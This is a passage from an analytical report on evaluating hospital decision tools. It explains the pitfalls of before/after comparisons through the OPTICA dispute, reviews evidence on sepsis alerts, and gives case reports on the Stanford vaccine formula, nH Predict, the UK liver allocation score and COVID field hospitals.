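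Johnson and colleagues call command centres a viable approach that hospitals should consider, while Mebrahtu and colleagues warn hospitals not to assume that patient flow or data quality will improve. Both can be right, because a hospital can run a command centre successfully without shortening patients' waits. The warning matters because the early reports were so encouraging. One organisation reported sending ambulances 43 minutes sooner and allocating beds to emergency patients 3.5 hours sooner, but Mebrahtu and colleagues, who cite these figures, note that such reports were not systematic studies. A board that relied on those figures, or on interviews with Bradford's staff, would have been much more confident than the measurements justify.

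### How a rising trend can look like a benefit

Before/after studies compare hospitals' results before and after they adopt a dashboard or alert, without a control group of similar hospitals that did not adopt one. These studies are cheap and easy to explain, but they can show a benefit where none exists.

Suppose a hospital sends 70% of patients home on the day they are ready to leave, and this figure rises by one percentage point every quarter because social care is improving. After two quarters, the hospital adopts a dashboard that has no effect on the figure.

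| | Before | Before | After | After | After | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients home on time | 70% | 71% | 72% | 73% | 74% | 75% |

The two quarters before adoption average 70.5% and the four quarters after it average 73.5%. The dashboard seems to have added three points. With a steady trend, the false gain is always

trend per quarter × (quarters before + quarters after) / 2.

Comparing a full year on each side, as NHS England does for OPTICA, ensures that both periods contain one winter. But it also increases the false gain, to four points in this example.

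An interrupted time series would avoid the mistake by extending the earlier trend to 72%, 73%, 74% and 75% and finding that the hospital did no better. However, estimating that trend requires many more than two earlier points, and the method can still go wrong if something else changes at the same time. If the government pays for extra care-home places in the month of adoption, the dashboard will appear to have caused the jump. Researchers want a comparison group because hospitals without the dashboard would show the same jump.

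Before/after comparisons can mislead even when there is no trend, because hospitals are more likely to buy a discharge tool after a terrible year, and a terrible year is usually partly bad luck. If a trust normally has 100 delays a week and adopts the tool after a year that averaged 115, a return to normal looks like a 13% improvement. These comparisons can also hide a real benefit. When delays are getting worse everywhere, a tool that holds them steady will appear to have had no effect.

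### OPTICA's reported results

OPTICA (Optimised Patient Tracking and Intelligent Choices Application) runs on the Federated Data Platform, like the emergency forecasting tool. NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)* describes real-time tracking and task management, though news reports sometimes call OPTICA an AI tool. Staff see a list of patients and the tasks left before each can leave, and managers see which beds are full.

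By the end of March 2026, NHS England counted 25 trusts as benefiting from the tool. Delay days are days that patients spend in hospital after staff have declared them medically fit to go home. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports that, between the 12 months before adoption and the 12 months after, delay days fell by an average of 13.58% for patients who stayed more than 7 days, 13.82% for those who stayed more than 14, and 15.25% for those who stayed 21 or more.

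NHS England's case study *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* reports that delay days per month for long-stay patients at the South Tyneside and Sunderland trust fell by 37% after the trust adopted the technology.

The Health Foundation (2026), a charity that researches health policy, compared trends at trusts that had adopted OPTICA with trends at those that had not. It found very similar levels of delay and no difference in the trend. Performance at the adopting trusts had already been improving gradually and continued to improve at about the same rate, as in the example above. At South Tyneside and Sunderland, it found a marked deterioration. The charity's chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, wrote that this was not a criticism of OPTICA, which staff might value and which might have other benefits.

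### Why the analyses disagree

NHS England says the two analyses measured different things. The UK Statistics Authority's *FOI reference* (2026), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, lists three differences. The Health Foundation included all patients from their first day in hospital, whereas NHS England counted only the longer stays that OPTICA is meant for. The Health Foundation also used other trusts as a comparison and measured occupied bed days, whereas NHS England compared each trust with its own past and counted delay days.

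NHS England's point about short stays is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many of the total delay days come from short stays. If patients who stay over a week account for 80% of all delay days, a 14% fall among them would cut the total by about 11%, which should show up in data on all patients. If they account for only 30%, the total would fall by about 4%, and ordinary fluctuation could hide that. The higher share seems more likely, because someone who stays five days can't be delayed for more than five.

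Looking only at long stays can also mislead, because delays help determine who counts as a long-stay patient. Suppose ten patients stay over a week, with an average of ten delay days each. The hospital then discharges other patients more slowly, and three more stay past seven days, with two delay days each. Total delay has risen from 100 days to 106, but the average per patient has fallen from 10 to 8.2, an apparent improvement of 18%. Anyone who reports an average for long stays should therefore also report the total.

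The second difference does not justify NHS England's published figures, because their weakness is that they lack a comparison group. But NHS England has also compared the trusts with others. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, describes an internal document that NHS England wrote in late 2025 in reply to the Health Foundation.

| | NHS England, published | Health Foundation | NHS England, unpublished |
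|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Stays of over 7, 14 or 21 days | All patients | Long-stay patients |
| Comparison | Same trusts, 12 months earlier | Trusts without OPTICA, and earlier trend | Trusts without OPTICA |
| Result at OPTICA trusts | Delay days down 13.6–15.3% | No noticeable improvement | Delay days down 14.1–14.9% |
| Result at other trusts | Not given | Very similar | Delay days up 2.9–3.5% |

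If correct, the unpublished figures put OPTICA trusts 17 or 18 percentage points ahead of the others, and are the best argument for the tool. If delays were growing elsewhere, the before/after figures may understate the benefit. But nobody outside NHS England can check which trusts it compared, or whether the adopters were already improving faster. Trusts that volunteer early for a discharge tool may well have also started other discharge projects. Koopman notes that the findings do not establish that OPTICA alone caused the reductions.

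The same document gives a 28% fall for patients whom staff managed directly through OPTICA. That figure needs more caution, since staff may have used the tool mostly for patients who were easier to discharge.

Louis Mosley, who heads the British business of Palantir, the tool's supplier, writes in *Ignore Palantir's political opponents and look at the data* (2026) that the Health Foundation is wrong and that the tool works.

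### The regulator's findings

Members of the public and journalists complained about NHS England's figures to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK. The regulator's statement of 22 July 2026, *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, dealt with how NHS England had presented the figures. The regulator did no quantitative analysis of its own, so it did not decide whether OPTICA works.

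NHS England had always described its method as a before/after comparison. On 6 June 2026 it added to its methods page that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect because it had not controlled for other variables. The regulator welcomed the addition and understood why many people saw it as a significant change. It was satisfied that NHS England's head statistician was independent, but wanted statisticians to have more influence over what press offices and ministers say. It also expected NHS England to ensure that ministers quote the figures accurately.

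NHS England agreed to put the warning on its main benefits page and to publish results for individual trusts. It also promised to highlight changes in its methods and to state that trusts write the case studies, which NHS England does not verify. An independent evaluation would give priority to OPTICA. According to a later letter to Dixon from the Office for Statistics Regulation, *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking*, NHS England had by then acted on its promises about OPTICA and invited the Health Foundation to comment on the evaluation plan.

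The warning is an improvement, but readers could easily miss its meaning. NHS England's benefits page still listed the OPTICA figures under "Impact: getting patients home faster" with the warning in place. A busy hospital director who sees that heading and a figure with two decimal places may not connect them with a sentence about uncontrolled variables much higher on the page.

### Counting benefits across the platform

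The same difficulty affects other tools on the platform. NHS England reports that trusts using its surgical scheduling tool treated 111,589 more patients in operating theatres than in the period before. *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove* (Adshead, 2026) reports the campaign group Foxglove's finding that about 30% of hospitals using the scheduling tools carried out fewer procedures than before. This is also a before/after comparison, so it doesn't show that the tool harmed those hospitals, only that a large national total can hide very different local results.

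Some of the numbers measure activity that may not help patients. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, said that the platform helps trusts find people on waiting lists who have died or already had treatment. Removing them shortens the list, but the people who remain won't necessarily be seen sooner. If a clinic cuts its list from 1,000 names to 900 by deleting people who would never have come, 900 patients are still waiting, as before.

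Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told the same committee that nobody could be sure of the benefits without evaluating what might have happened anyway. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, had visited two hospitals that use the platform. When the committee asked whether she was happy with how hospitals were using it, she replied, "Of course I am, because I went to physically see it." Visitors can find out whether staff find a screen useful, but not how long patients would have waited without it.

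In June 2026, NHS England said that 137 trusts were reporting benefits from the Palantir platform, but that number is doubtful. NHS England deleted its benefits list in November after 29 of those trusts said they barely used the platform, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list*.

### A contract decision before the evaluation

The government decided on the contract in November 2026. Health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir will continue to supply the platform until 2029 and that a new tender will begin in late 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Hegarty (2026), writing for Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objects that ministers could have ended the contract sooner but continued it for two more years.

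The independent evaluation will come too late for both decisions unless its team publishes early results. Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026) schedules the final report for April 2029. According to Powell, the contract started in March 2024 with an initial term of three years, so a two-year extension would end in March 2029, a month before the report. Officials told the committee in June that a separate commercial review would inform the decision on the extension.

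The evaluation should answer much of the OPTICA dispute. The team plans an interrupted time series for every trust with enough data, and will pool the results to see whether they recur at trusts that adopted on different dates. The same improvement at 20 trusts in 20 different months would be harder to attribute to coincidence than an improvement at one trust. Where the data allow, the team will also compare adopters with similar trusts that haven't adopted. It will include places where adoption went slowly, so that keen early users don't dominate the results. It will fix its definitions and methods before looking at outcomes.

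The researchers also plan to look for harm. They want to examine readmissions, since a hospital could cut delay days by sending people home too early. They hope to compare results by ethnicity and local deprivation, if the records are complete enough. They will also use interviews and a national survey to ask about unintended effects such as extra work.

If no data exist on trusts without a tool, the team will instead compare departments in the same trust that use the tool a lot with those that use it little. This is a weaker test because a department with a spare manager may both log in more often and discharge patients faster, so the team could mistake the manager's effect for the tool's.

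The strategy rules out randomisation as neither feasible nor appropriate for tools already in use across the NHS. That is true of trusts that have adopted OPTICA, but NHS England could randomise the order in which the remaining trusts receive it. A Saudi trial of sepsis alerts used this approach.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis can kill within hours, and early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning. Epic, a supplier of medical records software, offered a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every few minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a large test of it.

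*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the data its developers used. The sepsis model ranked a stay with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

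At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Of those, 843 involved sepsis, about one in eight. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, two-thirds of all patients with sepsis. Clinicians had recognised many of the flagged cases without help. Among the flagged patients, 183 had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

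The model became less reliable when the pandemic changed who was in hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, but staff had many more warnings to handle at an already difficult time.

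These results apply to an earlier version of the model, which Epic has since revised. The health news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company had changed its definition of sepsis onset and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A hospital with the newer version needs to test it on its own patients, because it can't assume that the model performs well or that it performs as badly as the old one did in Michigan.

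### Alerts that may have saved lives

Other sepsis alerts have more encouraging results. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals. The TREWS system had flagged all of them before anyone gave antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients. This is good evidence that a prompt response is associated with survival, but weaker evidence that the alert itself reduced deaths, because a ward where someone answers within three hours probably has more staff to care for the patient in other ways.

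*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated another system, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in San Diego. After its introduction, the in-hospital death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers expected from earlier data. Their statistical model allowed for earlier trends, so the study avoids crediting COMPOSER with a decline that had already begun. But it had no comparison hospitals, so another change at the same time could explain some of the difference.

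The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a much simpler alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert used a short rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Every ward eventually received it, but in random order, so the researchers could compare wards with and without alerts at the same time. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts.

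The design addresses the problems that affected Bradford and OPTICA, because a national trend affects wards on both sides of the comparison and keen wards can't choose to go first. It also suits a health service that wants every hospital to have a tool eventually but can't install it everywhere at once.

### How false alerts use up attention

Checking alerts takes nurses' time away from other work. If each check takes five minutes, the 38 checks in Michigan add up to more than three hours for each patient the alert could have helped. That may be worthwhile to save a life, but only where nurses have enough time to do the checks.

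When staff don't have time to check every alert, making the alerts more sensitive can mean they find fewer patients. Suppose a team can properly check 50 alerts a week, and ten patients a week develop sepsis. At a low threshold, the software raises 200 alerts and flags nine of the ten patients. If the team checks 50 of those alerts in no particular order, it can expect to find two or three of the patients with sepsis. At a higher threshold, the software raises 50 alerts and flags six patients, and the team finds all six because it can check every alert. Experienced nurses would choose which alerts to check first, so the real gap should be smaller, but a supplier who advertises only the nine out of ten leaves out how many of those patients staff will have time to reach.

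A nurse who ignores an alert after seeing seven false ones for every true one may be responding to the software's actual error rate rather than being careless. Her under-reliance partly results from the alert threshold the hospital chose. The harm comes when she discounts the next alert without looking at the patient.

Frequent warnings on bed and staffing dashboards can make managers pay less attention in the same way. If a capacity display turns red on 25 days out of 30, red no longer helps a manager decide when to open a ward. She has to phone around to find out how bad the day is, which the display was meant to make unnecessary. A hospital could measure this by logging how often each warning appears, how often anyone acts on it, and how often the shortage then arrives. It needs to record the actions because, as with calls to likely no-shows, a warning can look like a false alarm when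 staff acted on it and prevented the problem.

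## Case reports of tools that shaped access to care

A case report follows one tool or decision closely enough to show how a score or forecast affected particular people. The cases below concern vaccines, nursing-home stays, donor livers, emergency treatment and field hospitals. Most involve allocation, so they resemble the use of hospital dashboards more than the experiments on diagnosis do. But the accounts come largely from journalists, court filings and people with a stake in the outcome, and nobody measured how much the decision-makers relied on the software.

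### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to rank staff for its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors still in training, made the list, although many of them treated COVID-19 patients. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that higher-ranking doctors with a lower risk of catching the virus from patients were chosen instead.

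*3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) explains that the formula applied rules people had written and did not use machine learning. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, staff got points for their age, job and the state's public health guidelines. The points for jobs and departments depended on figures such as how common COVID-19 was in each. Stanford's leaders reportedly told a chief resident that the formula also used each person's place of work. According to NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020), residents apparently had no assigned location and most were young, so they ranked low on both location and age.

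An invented example shows why these were separate faults. Suppose the formula gives up to ten points each for age and exposure at work. A 68-year-old doctor who now sees patients only by video gets ten for age and four for her department, a total of 14. A 30-year-old resident on a COVID-19 ward should get two for age and ten for exposure, but he gets only the two for age because his record lacks a location. Correcting the record would raise his total to 12, still below the older doctor's.

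Age deserved some weight, because older people were more likely to die if they caught the virus. But the number of deaths that a dose prevents depends on a product:

chance of catching the virus × chance of dying from it.

Multiplying the risk of infection by the risk of serious illness gives a low score to anyone with almost no exposure, whereas in a points total a high risk of serious illness can make up for low exposure. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the audit of the US care-management algorithm, looked at Stanford's formula and told the San Francisco Chronicle that it seemed to put too much weight on who would get seriously ill and too little on who would get infected.

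Residents noticed the problem, and their chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday 17 December. Residents protested outside the hospital the next morning. The leaders apologised that day, took "complete responsibility" and admitted that they should have acted faster. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reports that they then dropped the formula. According to one resident, staff queued for the rest of Friday until the doses ran out. A new committee took over the revised plan, and Stanford vaccinated more than 2,000 health workers by the end of the weekend.

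The chief residents also alleged that somebody had found the error on Tuesday and that leaders had decided not to correct it before releasing the plan. The apology did not confirm this. If the allegation is true, the leaders used the list after Tuesday knowing it was wrong, not because they trusted it too much.

The events before Tuesday are harder to classify. A neurology resident told NPR that people had reviewed the results several times. The reviewers may have missed the gap because they trusted the formula, which would be an omission error, or they may have had no easy way to see it. A list of 5,000 names doesn't show who is absent, but a count by job would have. If 20,000 staff had been eligible, for instance, a lottery would have picked about 325 residents. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that a trial run on real staff data would have exposed the fault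 quickly.

Two other Californian health systems avoided this problem. At UCSF, doctors, managers and ethics experts put everyone who worked in high-risk areas into one priority group, from surgeons to cleaners. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there. Kaiser Permanente also relied on a group of experts and never considered an algorithm. UCSF's approach was still a very simple formula, but it used a better variable, whether someone worked in a high-risk area, so its example doesn't show that committees are safer than formulas.

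### Predicted lengths of stay and US insurance cover

Many older Americans get their public health insurance through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for time in a skilled nursing facility, where patients receive daily nursing or rehabilitation. When the plan stops paying, patients have to leave, pay for their own care or appeal.

UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to help manage such stays for UnitedHealth's plans. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home.

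UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the formal division of labour. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve cover but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, called the tool "a guide" for planning care, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a report by Becker's.

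Even on the company's account, the prediction can affect cover indirectly. Coordinators use it to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies, though the company says the schedule depends on their clinical judgement. If doctors wrongly ended cover after 5% of reviews, a patient's chance of wrongly losing it would rise from 5% with one review to 19% with four, even if no doctor saw the prediction.

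According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, dates the target to 2023 and says staff who missed it risked discipline.

One percent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target instead applied to a coordinator's average, 50 such patients would have a combined projection of 1,000 days and could exceed it by only ten. Two patients who each needed an extra week would exceed that allowance unless others left early.

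A coordinator who keeps to a prediction because she fears for her job may not believe it. If STAT's report is right, the problem is pressure from managers rather than automation bias, and teaching staff to be more sceptical of software would do little about it. The pressure could also make the tool look accurate, because stays would match the predictions whether or not patients were ready to leave.

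Families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that his plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that medical records show the fractures, that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf and that the plan did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies liability. The dispute is over whether nH Predict caused the denial.

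The complaint also alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The lawsuit bases its "90% error rate", which is often quoted online, on this share of successful appeals. For 10,000 patients with a denial, those figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. They don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also common among Medicare Advantage insurers. Potter notes that patients and providers appealed about 12% of the prior authorisation requests these insurers denied in 2023, and won more than 80% of the time. The 90% figure is a reason to worry about people who don't appeal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

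In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (*Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, also by Becker's). The main question is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of internal documents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

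In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because in September the court gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose further extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). As of 4 September, the court had not certified a class, according to UnitedHealth's answer.

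A verdict for the plaintiffs would establish that the company broke its contract, but not how many patients left too early, because the judge ruled that federal Medicare law prevents the court from deciding whether individual denials were medically reasonable.

### The British liver score

Until 2018, the UK offered livers from dead donors to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that oversees organ donation, then introduced a national scheme. For most adults, it ranks patients by a transplant benefit score and offers each liver to the patient at the top, though surgeons can decline it.

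NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the difference between two predictions for the same patient:

score = survival over five years with this liver − survival over five years on the waiting list.

The five-year limit matters most for younger patients. The figures below are invented, and the first three rows count only survival within the next five years.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
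|---|---|---|
| Years without a transplant | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Years with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Benefit within five years | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Lifetime benefit | 26 | 9 |

The score gives the liver to the older patient, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years of life. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), which patient groups submitted to a review of the scheme, says that the limit dates from a time when longer-term data were lacking. It asks the transplant authority to give more weight to years beyond the fifth. It also quotes a criticism that the way the algorithm treats age leads it to predict a greater benefit for older patients.

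In a Lancet critique, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argue that patients and clinicians can understand allocation decisions only if the algorithm is transparent. The scheme's score ranks people with chronic liver disease and people with liver cancer on one list, which is difficult to do fairly. A patient with a small tumour and a working liver may seem safe to leave waiting, but her tumour could grow too large for a transplant. Past records could make her seem safer than she is if earlier patients like her got a transplant before their cancer became dangerous.

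There is also a good case for the scheme. After it began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, but death rates became similar across ages and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. Since these are before/after comparisons, other changes may explain part of the improvement. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues instead compared different rules on the same patients, whose records had not gone into the models. They simulated who would have received livers under rules based on need, on survival after transplant, or on the difference between them. But the simulation counted survival over only five years, so it can't show what young patients lose after that.

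NHS Blood and Transplant has since updated the score's estimates and run new simulations. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Lancet critique, also co-wrote the paper on the update with the organisation's statisticians. The scheme then went through the review that the patient groups responded to in September 2025. Their response refers to the "current five-year cap", so the limit was still in place.

This dispute is about what a fair ranking should count. Counting lifetime benefit would help the 30-year-old, but it could leave a 65-year-old with little chance of a transplant even when she is much closer to death. Automation bias has little to do with the dispute. The authority had decided in advance that the ranking would determine the offer, so nobody at a hospital misread the score or trusted it too much.

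### A nurse who refused a sepsis protocol

Adam Hart, an experienced nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

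Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that extra fluid could end up in her lungs, because dialysis patients' kidneys can't remove it normally. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

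The account depends mainly on Hart, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the patient. An earlier news report carried by the Manila Bulletin also says the protocol called for a large dose of fluid and that Hart identified the kidney problem when he examined her. This adds some support, but Hart may be the source of both versions.

The alert may have been right, since a dialysis patient can have sepsis and low blood pressure is one of its signs. If so, the error was attaching one standard treatment to every alert. Even a perfect model would have triggered the same order, so earlier findings about how often sepsis models raise false alarms are not much help here.

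The charge nurse's response looks more like automation bias, because Hart had presented contrary evidence and the charge nurse still followed the alert. But the charge nurse may have been defending the protocol rather than the software. Delay can kill patients with sepsis, and staff who depart from a protocol may have to justify themselves if the patient dies. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the charge nurse would have given the same order if the warning about sepsis had come from a colleague instead of a computer.

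Hospital policy can also force staff to act on alerts they doubt. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but bedside staff had to check every one. This took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

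UC Davis Health, also in California, handled a similar complaint differently. In 2023 it gave patients on a bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor called BioButton that tracked their vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said the alerts were vague and often turned up nothing. The hospital kept its existing monitors running alongside the sensors for about a year, which let it compare the two. It found no clear advantage in the sensors and stopped using them.

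### Surge forecasts and empty field hospitals

Searches up to December 2026 found no documented case of a forecast that sent beds or staff to the wrong site, which would be the closest match to an allocation dashboard's failure. The evidence doesn't link any one of the field hospitals that the United States built for COVID-19 to a wrong forecast, although they look like obvious candidates.

Forecasts influenced the programme as a whole. In March 2020 the US Army Corps of Engineers began looking for buildings to convert, and it eventually assessed more than 1,000 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Alternate Care Sites (ACSs)*. When a reporter asked how officials decided where to build, the Corps's commander, Todd Semonite, replied, "The biggest thing is modeling." Conklin's *COVID-19*, an article for the mapping company Esri, describes a dashboard the Corps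 built with Esri's software. The dashboard put several epidemic models on one graph so officials could see which were more optimistic, and it showed predicted demand for intensive care beds by state and county.

Many of the beds then stood empty, as KPBS reported in *U.S. Field Hospitals Stand Down, Most Without Treating Any COVID-19 Patients* (2020). In *U.S. Field Hospitals*, Yuan, Sherryn and colleagues surveyed 75 planned or completed sites at the end of April 2020. By then 43 had opened, 29 were closed or unfinished, and officials had cancelled three.

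Yuan and colleagues compare one model's forecast peak of 260,000 infections a day with an actual peak of 32,000 confirmed cases. The eightfold gap is not a reliable measure of the model's error, because many infected people were never tested. The forecast may also have helped lower the actual peak, if people stayed at home because of it.

Two field hospitals in New York had very different results. The Javits Center, a converted convention centre, admitted few patients because its admission rules were strict, even though many had asked to transfer there. The Central Park field hospital, which worked almost as an extra ward of Mount Sinai Hospital and provided intensive care, admitted 142 patients in its first week. The rules about whom each site could treat explain this difference better than a forecast of demand for the whole city could.

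Yuan and colleagues found a pattern that might point to a misleading display. Field hospitals tended to open earlier in states with more total confirmed cases, and this link was stronger than the link with cases per 100,000 people. California ranked 6th by total cases and 35th by cases per 100,000. The researchers suggest that the rising totals may have had a psychological effect on officials. But at the same infection rate, a state with ten times as many people needs about ten times as many beds, so it is partly sensible to consider totals. The totals were also counts of past cases, not forecasts.

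The choice of sites also depended on practical matters. Semonite praised convention centres because they have water and drains throughout the floor, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. A city with a large convention centre might therefore get a field hospital before a city with a worse forecast but no suitable building. Yuan and colleagues say little is known about how officials made these decisions.

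Building a field hospital can be the right decision even if it stays empty. Suppose one costs $20 million, has a 10% chance of being needed, and would save 200 lives if it were. On average it would save 20 lives, at $1 million each. Many governments would pay that, even knowing that nine out of ten such hospitals would stay empty. A spokeswoman for Michigan's sites told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that hospitals were coping better than before but that the state still wanted the beds in reserve. Showing false confidence would require evidence that officials treated the forecast as more certain than it was, or ignored better local information.

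### Which errors become public

The cases differ in who could have overruled the tool and in what went wrong. The last column of the table gives the evidence that would point to automation bias.

| Case | Who could overrule the tool | Best-supported explanation | Evidence that would suggest automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford formula | Stanford's leaders | Missing data and badly chosen weights | Reviewers saw the gap and assumed the formula was right |
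| nH Predict | naviHealth's doctors | Disputed, with reported pressure from managers | Doctors deny cover more often when shown a shorter prediction for equally ill patients |
| Liver score | The transplant authority, by changing the rules | A five-year limit on the benefits counted | Surgeons accept unsuitable livers because the score is high |
| Sepsis alert | The charge nurse and doctors | A protocol that didn't fit a dialysis patient | The charge nurse would have questioned the same warning from a colleague |
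| Field hospitals | Federal, state and local officials | Caution, strict admission rules and fewer patients than feared | Officials had better local evidence and followed the forecast anyway |

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Stanford's leaders approved a list that left out almost all of their residents, so people reviewing an algorithm's output won't necessarily notice that a large group is missing. If Hart's account is accurate, an alert can lead to an order within minutes, and a nurse may have to defy a superior to stop it.

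Published cases can't show how common such errors are, because whether an error becomes public depends partly on whom it affects. Stanford's residents worked together, had a council to speak for them and could see who was getting the vaccine. A frail patient whom a discharge team never calls doesn't know there was a list. Such omissions could be far more common than the published cases suggest. Ten published cases would represent 1,000 errors if one in 100 became public, or 100,000 if one in 10,000 did. Nobody knows the true proportion, or how often staff used the same tools without harm.

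## What hospitals check and what the rules require

Simply counting the people on Stanford's vaccine list by job would have exposed the gap in it. The best figures on how often hospitals check their tools come from a yearly US survey, which mostly concerns scores for individual patients. It covers scheduling but not forecasts of beds or demand. Many of the laws that apply to hospital AI also concern decisions about individuals, so a forecast for a whole hospital can fall outside them.

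### The US hospital survey

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), a data brief from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), reports results from an American Hospital Association survey. The association sends the survey to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems usually fills it in. The brief covers non-federal acute care hospitals, of which 58% replied in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

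The hospitals that didn't reply were more often small, rural and independent, according to Huang, Lyu and colleagues' *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025), which uses the same surveys. Both analyses give extra weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that replied least. But if hospitals with a good AI programme were more willing to reply than similar hospitals without one, weighting can't correct for that.

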